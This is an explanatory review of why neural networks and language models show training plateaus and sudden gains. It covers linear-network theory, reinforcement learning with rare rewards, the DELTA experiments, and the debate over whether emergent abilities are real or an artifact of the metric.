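The plateau also depends on the network's design, not just on the task and the measure. Two of the tested designs had no plateau, and their error fell in a roughly straight line from the start. These networks had 100 or 1,000 hidden units that each raised their input to the power k, an operation that suits a problem about products of k values.

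When Barak and colleagues reused a small fixed set of examples, the networks memorised them first and solved the general problem much later. The same task can therefore produce either a plain plateau or grokking, depending on whether the examples are new or reused.

### Shortening and lengthening the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested a possible cause of the delay by changing it directly. They trained a small transformer to take a list of 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Each training step used 256 new lists.

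The network soon learned to copy the first number but made little progress on the sums. During this time it also tended to give the same number repeatedly. A network that gets the first number right and guesses the other 15 scores about 12%, so a network on a plateau can already have learned an easy part of the task.

To add the right pair, a transformer has to use the right positions in the list, which it does through a mechanism called attention. Between steps 50 and 150, the network's error barely fell, but the share of its attention on the right positions rose noticeably. The network learned faster when Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by ten from the start of training, and the plateau lasted longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. A new network that started with a fully trained network's attention settings had no significant plateau, while one that started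 with other trained parts still had one.

This is better evidence of a cause than a measure that merely improves before the score does. It also helps explain the plateau, because the later parts of the network could not learn to add the right numbers until attention supplied them.

### A case with an exact solution

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes a network simple enough to solve on paper. It has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning it only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A feature here is a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs, and s is the strength of that link in the data.

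The signal passes through a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it, so the network's own version of the link has strength u = ab. Training reduces the squared gap (s − ab)², which changes the two weights at the rates

τ·da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ·db/dt = a(s − ab).

The constant τ is larger when each training step is smaller. Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, so if both start near zero, neither can grow quickly. The product rule gives τ·du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² is 2u. Then

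τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the equation of a logistic curve. If u starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s/(1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st/τ)).

The network has half-learned the feature at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1), which for small u₀ is almost exactly (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀). The rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/2s)·ln 81, regardless of u₀. With s = 1 and τ = 1,000 steps, the curve reaches each level at the step shown below.

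| Starting strength u₀ | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 2,355 | 3,453 | 4,552 |
| One millionth | 5,809 | 6,908 | 8,006 |
| One million-millionth | 12,717 | 13,816 | 14,914 |

The rise takes about 2,200 steps in every row, and a smaller starting strength only delays it. Weaker features start rising later and take longer to rise. If s is 0.5 and u₀ is one millionth, the network reaches the halfway point at step 13,122 and the rise takes 4,394 steps. A network with several features therefore learns the strongest first.

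During the apparent plateau, u doubles about every 347 steps. In the middle row, u takes 4,600 steps to reach 1% of its final value, s, and the squared error has fallen by only 2% by then. But the log-odds, ln(u/(s − u)), rise in a straight line throughout training. A chess program's log-odds of beating a fixed opponent also rise in a straight line when it gains rating points at a constant rate.

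Without the hidden layer, a single weight w would represent the link and follow τ·dw/dt = s − w, so it would learn fastest at the beginning. In this example, the two networks can represent the same link and they learn from the same data. The network with the hidden layer starts slowly only because it stores the link as a product of two small numbers.

The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the features from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks with small random starting weights, as well as a nonlinear network on the same task, and the solution described both reasonably well. They thought its fit to nonlinear networks would probably vary from task to task.

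### Waiting near a saddle point

When a and b are both zero, neither weight changes, even though the network has learned nothing. This is a saddle point, where the error surface is level but falls away in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass. A network with small starting weights begins training near such a point, so it learns slowly at first.

More layers can make the wait far longer. Suppose a feature passes through r layers whose weights all have the same small size a. Each weight's growth rate is proportional to the product of the other weights, a^(r−1). With one layer, the weight grows at a constant rate from the start. With two, it grows in proportion to its own size, which gives the exponential start of the logistic curve. With three, it grows in proportion to its square, so it starts much more slowly and speeds up more sharply later.

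*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proved that this pattern also holds for a broad class of nonlinear networks. If r layers start with weights of size ε, the time the network takes to leave the saddle point does not depend on ε when r = 1. It grows as ln(1/ε) when r = 2 and as ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore makes this time about 3 times as long when two layers start with small weights, 100 times for three layers and 10,000 times for four. Layers whose weights start at normal size have only a minor effect.

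The wait also becomes longer as individual inputs become less correlated with the right answer. The theory requires some correlation, so it does not cover sparse parity, where no single input is correlated with the answer.

Theories of saddle points also predict different numbers of jumps because they describe different networks. In Saxe's model, the network learns features one after another, but in Rawal and DeWeese's model, which has a single output, several features start to grow and leave the first saddle point together.

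Saddle points can also arise when two hidden units do the same job, so that the network behaves like a smaller one. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied this in a network with two hidden units and noisy training data. The network passed through a plateau, came near the best solution and then moved away from it as it began to fit the noise. They proved that, under certain conditions, training ends in this overfitted state, but their account of how saddle points influence the path to it is partly conjecture.

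### Smooth averages of abrupt curves

A score that covers many skills can rise smoothly even if the network learns each skill abruptly. Averaging over a group of animals can hide abrupt learning in the same way. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam compared the learning curves of individual animals with group averages. The averages rose gradually, but most individuals went from hardly responding to responding almost fully within a short time, at different points in the experiment.

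If 100 rats each go from 0 to 100% in a single trial, and one rat makes the jump on each trial, the average rises in a straight line by one percentage point per trial, although no rat improves gradually. If most of the jumps come around the fiftieth trial, the average is an S-curve. In both cases, the shape of the average depends only on when the rats learned. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning from the psychologist William Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average. *Slow or sudden* attributes the common view that animals learn slowly to group averaging and other practices, and *Revisiting Hebb* raises the same doubt about averaging in studies where people memorise repeated lists.

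But when Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the responses of individual rats, he found that many began to improve late and then did so fairly gradually rather than in a step. A model in which learning is fastest at the start fitted equally well, provided that a rat responds only once its learning passes a threshold. Even a single animal's curve can therefore start slowly because the experimenter can't observe learning below that threshold.

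In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, a similar explanation for why large neural networks improve smoothly. In this model, a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k², so that the tenth comes up a hundredth as often as the first. A network with the first ten skills then fails on about 5.8% of cases, one with 100 fails on 0.6% and one with 1,000 on 0.06%. The error follows a power law, with no visible steps. When the researchers trained networks on a mixture of sparse parity problems that came up with different frequencies, the networks learned each problem abruptly, but the total error fell smoothly.

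A system's overall performance can improve smoothly even when some of its abilities appear suddenly. AlphaZero's rating rose smoothly while the concepts it used developed at different times. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that a small language model trained on Shakespeare changed abruptly from producing fragments to producing recognisable words, although its error curve did not show the change. This result comes from a single model with 3.6 million weights, so it does not show how common such changes are.

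### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that a model can learn steadily while its score stays flat. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in large systems, because researchers chose tasks and settings that make the effect easy to see. Power and colleagues describe the effect as much more pronounced on their small arithmetic tables than on natural data.

Large language models see most of their training text once or a few times, so plateaus on fresh data are a closer comparison than grokking. These models also learn many things at once. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetitive output, and a related change inside the models, early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly available language models. Both signs accompany a plateau in the small networks, but they do not show that a large model later learned any particular skill abruptly.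 Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one network doing one kind of sum, and a large model combines many more mechanisms on harder problems.

Every training step in these experiments gives the network at least a little information about the right answer, so the experiments do not cover a language model that learns only from rewards and never receives one. The sudden gains known as emergent abilities also need separate evidence, because they appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes.

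A plateau that lasts only hours or weeks of training can still produce a jump between one released model and the next because, as Rawal and DeWeese point out, a finished model lacks whatever it had not learned when training stopped. In the middle row of the table, a network trained for 5,000 steps has learned 2% of the feature, while a next version trained for 10,000 steps has learned 99.8%.

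## Reinforcement learning on problems a language model never solves at first

In the small-network experiments, researchers supplied the right answer to every training example. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. An attempt usually earns a reward of 1 if it is entirely right and 0 otherwise. A model that almost never succeeds gets very few rewards, so it learns slowly or not at all. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by playing against itself.

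### Why a low start is slow

The simplest case has one type of problem and a model with one adjustable number, θ. The model solves the problem with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

so θ is the log-odds of success. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Policy-gradient methods, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, make rewarded attempts more likely. After a success, θ rises in proportion to 1 − p, which is the slope of ln p. After a failure the reward is 0 and θ stays where it is. Successes come with probability p, so θ rises at an average rate of p(1 − p), and

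dp/dt = p(1 − p) · p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, this is about p². One factor of p comes from successes being rare, and the other from p barely changing with θ when p is close to zero.

Suppose instead that a teacher shows the model a correct solution at every step. Now θ rises by 1 − p every time, and

dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models in general. Reinforcement learning follows the slope of the success rate p, while learning from correct answers follows the slope of ln p, which is 1/p times as steep, or 1,000 times as steep when p is 0.1%.

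The time p takes to rise from one value to another is the integral of 1 divided by the rate over that range. For learning by trial and error, this time is the change in −1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p). For learning from correct answers, it is the change in ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p).

| Success rate | Time by trial and error | Time with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
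| 1% to 50% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 50% to 99% | 108 | 103 |

A model that learns by trial and error and starts with one success in a thousand attempts spends four-fifths of its training reaching one in a hundred. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about a million units of training time to reach one in a hundred, while a model trained on correct answers needs nine.

The rise also looks more abrupt than a logistic curve. Starting from 0.1%, the success rate takes about 500 units to double, then about 250 to double again, and each later doubling takes roughly half as long as the one before. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, the early doublings all took the same time.

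Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and what they learn on one problem affects the others, so these times are only illustrative. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, for a choice among many actions, the expected reward after t steps falls short of the best possible by at most 5/(tc²), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. If c is ten times lower, the guaranteed time to reach a given expected reward is a hundred times longer, compared with ten times in the one-parameter case. This time is an upper limit, so actual learning can be faster.

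The most popular method for language models, GRPO, partly corrects for rare successes. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets the score (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by s gives more weight to problems with very low or very high success rates. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) work out the weights in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In the one-parameter model, these weights reduce the three trial-and-error times to about 43, 20 and 20 if the groups are very large. But with groups of 16, a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails every attempt 98% of the time. Every reward then equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

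A model that starts with a low success rate can still improve if some of its attempts succeed. Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on puzzles in which it had to write an equation that reaches a target number. Its success rate rose from 2.5% to about 74% in roughly 200 training steps. Methods that gave extra weight to hard problems then raised it to about 80%, while with GRPO it levelled off. When the researchers started with models that already solved 30 to 40% of their problems, the extra weight made no noticeable difference.

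### When every attempt fails

Several methods are meant to give the model something to learn from before its first success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested three of them, along with ordinary reinforcement learning, on a search puzzle. The model receives a list of connections that form a star with ten branches of ten points each, and must find the path from the centre to a given tip. The starting model, with 1.5 billion weights, never found the correct path.

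All four methods failed. Two of them are designed to reward good intermediate steps, but they score a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely, so if no attempt ever succeeds, every step scores equally badly. Prakash and Buvanesh then scored the steps with stronger helper models, which solved the puzzle 65% and 85% of the time. This produced rewards for individual steps, but the model still didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words. All four methods worked on a smaller star with three branches of three points, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

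The model eventually learned the large puzzles, without any change to the training method, when half of the training puzzles were easier stars with five branches of five points each. Stars with two long branches did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches before answering. Stars with five very short branches did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection.

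### The DELTA experiments

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems grouped into families. The problems in a family come from one template, so researchers can train a model on one kind of problem without mixing in others.

The researchers wanted problems unlike anything in a model's earlier training, so they adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

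The main starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion weights. It solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 HAS problems, using 48 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. The model made no progress when it was trained with only a pass-or-fail reward.

They then trained it in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed. The model learned to pass more of them, but this progress soon stopped, and almost no program passed every test.
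2. They switched to a reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts earned it. The success rate then shot up to nearly 100%, and the trained model could also solve the test problems it had not trained on.

The plateau lasted about 350,000 attempts, at 768 attempts per step. Training took three days per 1,000 steps on 16 high-end processors, according to the paper, so the plateau lasted a little over a day.

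The first stage probably worked by making complete solutions rare instead of practically absent. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 768 attempts per step produce a success about every 13 steps, which is enough for the slow part of the trial-and-error curve to begin. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, after the late improvement in supervised training, but their model was failing during its plateau and had no memorised answers to use.

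The same kind of jump appeared in three other runs. One trained Nvidia's Nemotron-14B on HAS, and another trained the Qwen model on REGEX, a different *Manufactoria* family. The third trained the Qwen model on six families of bouncing-ball simulation problems together, and the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. But the Qwen model could already solve a few of the REGEX and bouncing-ball problems before training, so HAS is the only family for which the paper reports both complete failure over many attempts and a later jump. On PREPEND, a harder *Manufactoria* family, partial credit raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution.

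Two attempts to shorten the HAS plateau had mixed results. Reusing earlier successful answers made the jump come earlier, but the success rate then climbed more slowly. When the model was also shown which tests it had failed, the jump again came earlier, but training became less stable.

### Smooth and uneven ranges of difficulty

Developers usually train on more than one kind of problem. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies training on a random mix of easy and hard problems. Its theory predicts that the model learns the problems from easiest to hardest even though no one schedules them that way, and that the gaps between levels of difficulty determine whether it progresses steadily or in jumps.

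In their model, a task is a chain of L operations. A small transformer can already perform each operation and has to learn which one comes next. It gets a reward only if the final result is right. Let Δ be the probability that it takes the right step, minus the probability of an arbitrary wrong one. The success rate is then about Δ^L, plus a small amount for lucky guesses, and the training signal from tasks of length L is proportional to

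Δ^L(1 − Δ).

If Δ were 0.9 at every length, the model would complete 59% of 5-step tasks, 21% of 15-step tasks and 0.9% of 45-step tasks. The 15-step tasks would still provide a useful signal, but the 45-step tasks would provide almost none. As the model improved on the shorter tasks, Δ would rise, and the model would start to complete the longest tasks often enough to learn from them. In the theory, Δ is also lower for longer tasks, which reduces their completion rates further.

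If the tasks at each level are only a few times longer than those at the last, the model starts to succeed at the next level while it is still learning the current one. If the gap in length is large, the model almost masters the current level before it starts to succeed at the next. The factor 1 − Δ is then close to zero for the short tasks, Δ^L is close to zero for the long ones, and training nearly stalls. Huang and colleagues proved that this stall, measured from 99% success at one level to 1% at the next, is much longer when the gaps are large. Whether the gaps are small or large, success at a given level rises from 1% to 99% comparatively quickly.

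They tested the prediction on a small transformer. The model made little progress when trained only on 15-step tasks or only on 45-step tasks. When trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, it learned each length in turn, with short plateaus. When trained on a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, its performance on the 35-step tasks stayed near zero throughout, although they were shorter than the 45-step tasks in the other mixture.

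They also trained two Qwen language models to multiply whole numbers, with a reward only for an exactly correct product. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. The larger model, with 4 billion weights, did learn five-digit multiplication. It learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication separately and could then multiply numbers of up to nine digits.

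In the mixed runs, the smaller model trained on multiplication with either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9. The larger model trained on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. Accuracy rose in steps from shorter to longer numbers when the gaps between lengths were small, but when the gaps were large, it plateaued for a long time on the middle length and stayed at zero on the longest. The larger model's comparison is less convincing because its longest problems had 10 digits in one mixture and 18 in the other, and 18-digit multiplication is harder in any mixture. The smaller model's longest problems had 9 digits in both.

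On this account, an ability should appear gradually if the training problems lead up to it in small steps, and suddenly if they do not. The model's size and the amount of training alone are not enough to predict which will happen. A developer could turn a long plateau into steady progress just by adding problems of intermediate difficulty.

However, Huang and colleagues varied only the length of the tasks. A harder problem may instead need a fact or method that no easier problem teaches. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues trained one model on REGEX problems and another on COMPR problems, which are about as difficult, before training both on HAS. The model trained on REGEX, which involves checking whether a tape matches a pattern, went on to nearly master HAS, while the model trained on COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number, made little progress. As with the two-branch stars, the easier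 problems have to teach something that the harder ones need.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 90%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

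*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

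With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to the hardest school word problems it had solved. On 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer used correct reasoning. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Later tests gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a model answered correctly only after training, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes cancelling a longer training run after a similar test. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the original model solved 20 and the trained one 19. The write-up acknowledges that the sample was small and that it did not try the longer training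 methods for which other researchers report new abilities.

The trial-and-error rule helps explain these results. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives each problem a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. This weight is largest when p is one half, so the model improves most on problems it solves fairly often. Problems it almost never solves contribute almost nothing, and its success rate on them can fall as its answers become less varied.

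HAS is the best counterexample because the original model failed 128 times on each problem and the trained model solved the family. But the original model's success rate may still have been above zero. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, it could have had a success rate of about one in 4,000 and still failed every time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also moved models beyond their earlier limit. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then used a different procedure with three rounds. In each round, a teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points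 over the original models. However, the teacher may have supplied the new methods, so the result is weaker evidence that a model can discover them by trial and error.

Part of the disagreement is about what "could already do" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's ability if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. Almost nothing a language model learns is new by that definition, because it normally gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would eventually contain a right answer, and base their argument on the original models succeeding within about a thousand attempts. For someone forecasting what a model will do in practice, a rise from one success in a million attempts to near certainty is a new ability.

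The results also depend on the starting model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well models already fit the task. Sun and colleagues think both effects are real and that the reward, the mixture of problems and their difficulty determine which dominates. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, so they are limited evidence about the much larger training runs at the leading companies.

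Reinforcement learning can appear to give a model a sudden new ability even if it only brings out what the model can already do. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply 50 values of +1 or −1. A quarter of the examples showed every intermediate product, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned to multiply correctly when it wrote out the steps, but its most likely response was to guess without them, so its score stayed at 50%. After a few rounds of reinforcement learning, it scored 100%.

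Worked solutions were nearly always right, while bare guesses were right half the time, so worked solutions made up a larger share of the correct answers than of all answers. If each round trains the model only on its correct answers, the odds of a worked solution double each time, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3. The method failed in some runs where reinforcement learning began too early, presumably because the model had not yet learned the worked solutions well enough.

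An observer could have predicted this jump by sampling varied responses instead of checking only the most likely one, since about 62% of the sampled responses were correct before reinforcement learning began. When successes are rarer, an observer can track 1/p, the average number of attempts per success. Under the trial-and-error rule, 1/p falls in a nearly straight line while p is small. In the example, it falls from 1,000 to 500 in the first 500 time units, while p rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Estimating 1/p requires enough attempts to get some successes, and on HAS, 128 attempts per problem produced none.

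## Arithmetic and exam questions: language models leaving chance level

The jumps in small networks and in reinforcement learning happened while a single model was training. Language models became known for sudden gains between finished models of different sizes. Researchers still disagree about how much of this suddenness comes from how the tests are scored.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3 was a family of eight OpenAI language models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights and all trained on the same amount of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports their results on ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 problems each. Each prompt contained some solved problems followed by a new one to complete. An answer counted only if all of it was right, a rule known as exact match.

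The largest model, with 175 billion weights, solved every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, solved half of the two-digit problems and less than 10% of everything else. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion.

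OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the largest model had not just memorised the sums. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Its score depended heavily on how many solved examples it was given. On four-digit addition, it got 4% with none, 14% with one and 25.5% with several.

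The rise from 8% to 80% looks sudden partly because OpenAI had no model of intermediate size. The largest model has 13 times as many weights as the next largest, and nobody knows what a model with 50 billion weights would have scored.

### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, they looked for tests on which models scored at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond that scale. They measured scale mainly by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

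| Task | First model above chance | Weights | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

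To see how common the pattern was, Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collaborative benchmark. They classed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, including finding checkmate in one move, no model did better than guessing. The remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted none of these descriptions. The sorting required judgment because "near chance" has no exact definition, so two of the researchers had to agree before labelling a task emergent. They found no clear trend in which types of task were emergent. Several simple arithmetic tests improved smoothly.

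The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train and prompt the model. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason. Training models to write out intermediate steps improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million weights. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion weights now solve 98.5 to 100% of simple addition problems without special training in arithmetic.

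Some researchers explain many of the jumps by one skill, the use of examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues that attributes the supposedly emergent abilities to this skill combined with memory and knowledge of language. Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence". In physics, it means that a system can be described in a new, simpler way, as when engineers treat a mass of molecules as a fluid. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden, and a jump in a test score does not show that it has occurred.

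### How exact match hides early progress

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities could be a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. A model may improve steadily at producing each part of an answer while its score does not rise on a test that gives credit only when the whole answer is correct.

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. If an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ.

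| Accuracy per token | 5-token answers right | 10-token answers right | 50-token answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 80% raises the score by only 11 points. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 49. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that researchers usually test only a few model sizes, so a curve like this can look like a jump between two widely spaced points.

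Exact-match scoring explains a long flat start better than a fast rise, because longer answers delay the rise without making it much faster. If the error per token starts at 20% and halves every year, scores on ten-token answers rise from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88% over four years. Scores on fifty-token answers rise in much the same way about 2.3 years later, because the error per token must be about a fifth as high to give the same score.

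GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition roughly fit this account. If every answer had four digits, and each digit was right or wrong independently, the scores of 1, 8 and 80% would correspond to accuracies per digit of 32, 53 and 95%. Accuracy per digit would then have risen by more than 20 points when size doubled from the first model to the second, and by about 11 points per doubling from the second to the largest, whereas the whole-answer score rose by about 7 points for the first doubling and 19 for each later one. These figures are rough because tokens can hold several digits and an error in carrying can make more than one digit wrong.

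*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported a similar observation. It tracked the loss on the correct answers to arithmetic problems, which falls as a model gives those answers more probability. The loss fell smoothly as models grew, but their answers also changed in kind. When researchers asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were, the smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly. A model that answers "Washington" twice has learned something about the second question, but would still get it wrong on an ordinary test.

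### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation before Schaeffer's paper and thought it incomplete. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. In addition, many of the emergent tasks were multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long string of tokens right.

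On six emergent tasks, the loss fell even while models scored at chance, which supports Schaeffer's view. But three of the six were multiple-choice tests, and on those the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. The two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose, so some of the earlier improvement did not make models better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

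*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the measures under which jumps had disappeared can improve even when a model gets no better at answering questions. One of them is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-option test, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence is wrong three-quarters of the time and averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although it is no better at picking the right answer.

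The same paper compares models by training loss, which measures how well they predict text in general, instead of by size. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, results stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a certain level and then improved. This happened with accuracy and also with two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, so on these two exams a smooth measure did not produce a smooth curve.

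Training loss also explains why the number of weights doesn't reliably predict whether a model will score above chance. DeepMind's Chinchilla left chance level on MMLU with a quarter as many weights as its predecessor, Gopher. But Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text, so the two used nearly the same amount of computation.

It is unclear why a threshold exists. One possibility is that many questions depend on a shared skill, such as matching an answer to its letter. A model without that skill would score at chance however much it knew, and once it learned the skill, its scores would rise in every subject. Similarly, the small networks could not add until they attended to the right numbers.

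### Luck between training runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that sudden gains can come from random variation between training runs, rather than from the metric or a fixed threshold. The researchers trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly.

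Following one seed across model sizes could therefore give either a smooth curve or a sudden jump. A jump appeared when the model of one size fell into the low group and the next size up fell into the high group. If the share of runs in the high group rises steadily from 10% to 90% as models grow, the average score rises steadily too, but someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump.

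Large language models are usually trained only once at each size because training is so expensive, so the points on Wei and colleagues' curves could in principle include lucky and unlucky runs. However, the experiments used small models on a narrow task, and several separately trained model families rose above chance on MMLU at similar amounts of computation, which luck alone would not produce.

### Which measure matters

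In practice, the whole answer often has to be right. A four-digit sum with three correct digits is still wrong. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point about token edit distance, one of the measures Schaeffer used, which counts how many tokens must change to correct an answer. On a word-unscrambling test, this measure improved steadily at first and then went flat, while exact match jumped. Token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

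*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* similarly argues that the choice of metric depends on what counts as mastering the task, as well as on mathematical form. As Hong and Hong note, Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some jumps could be genuine and encouraged researchers to look for changes inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

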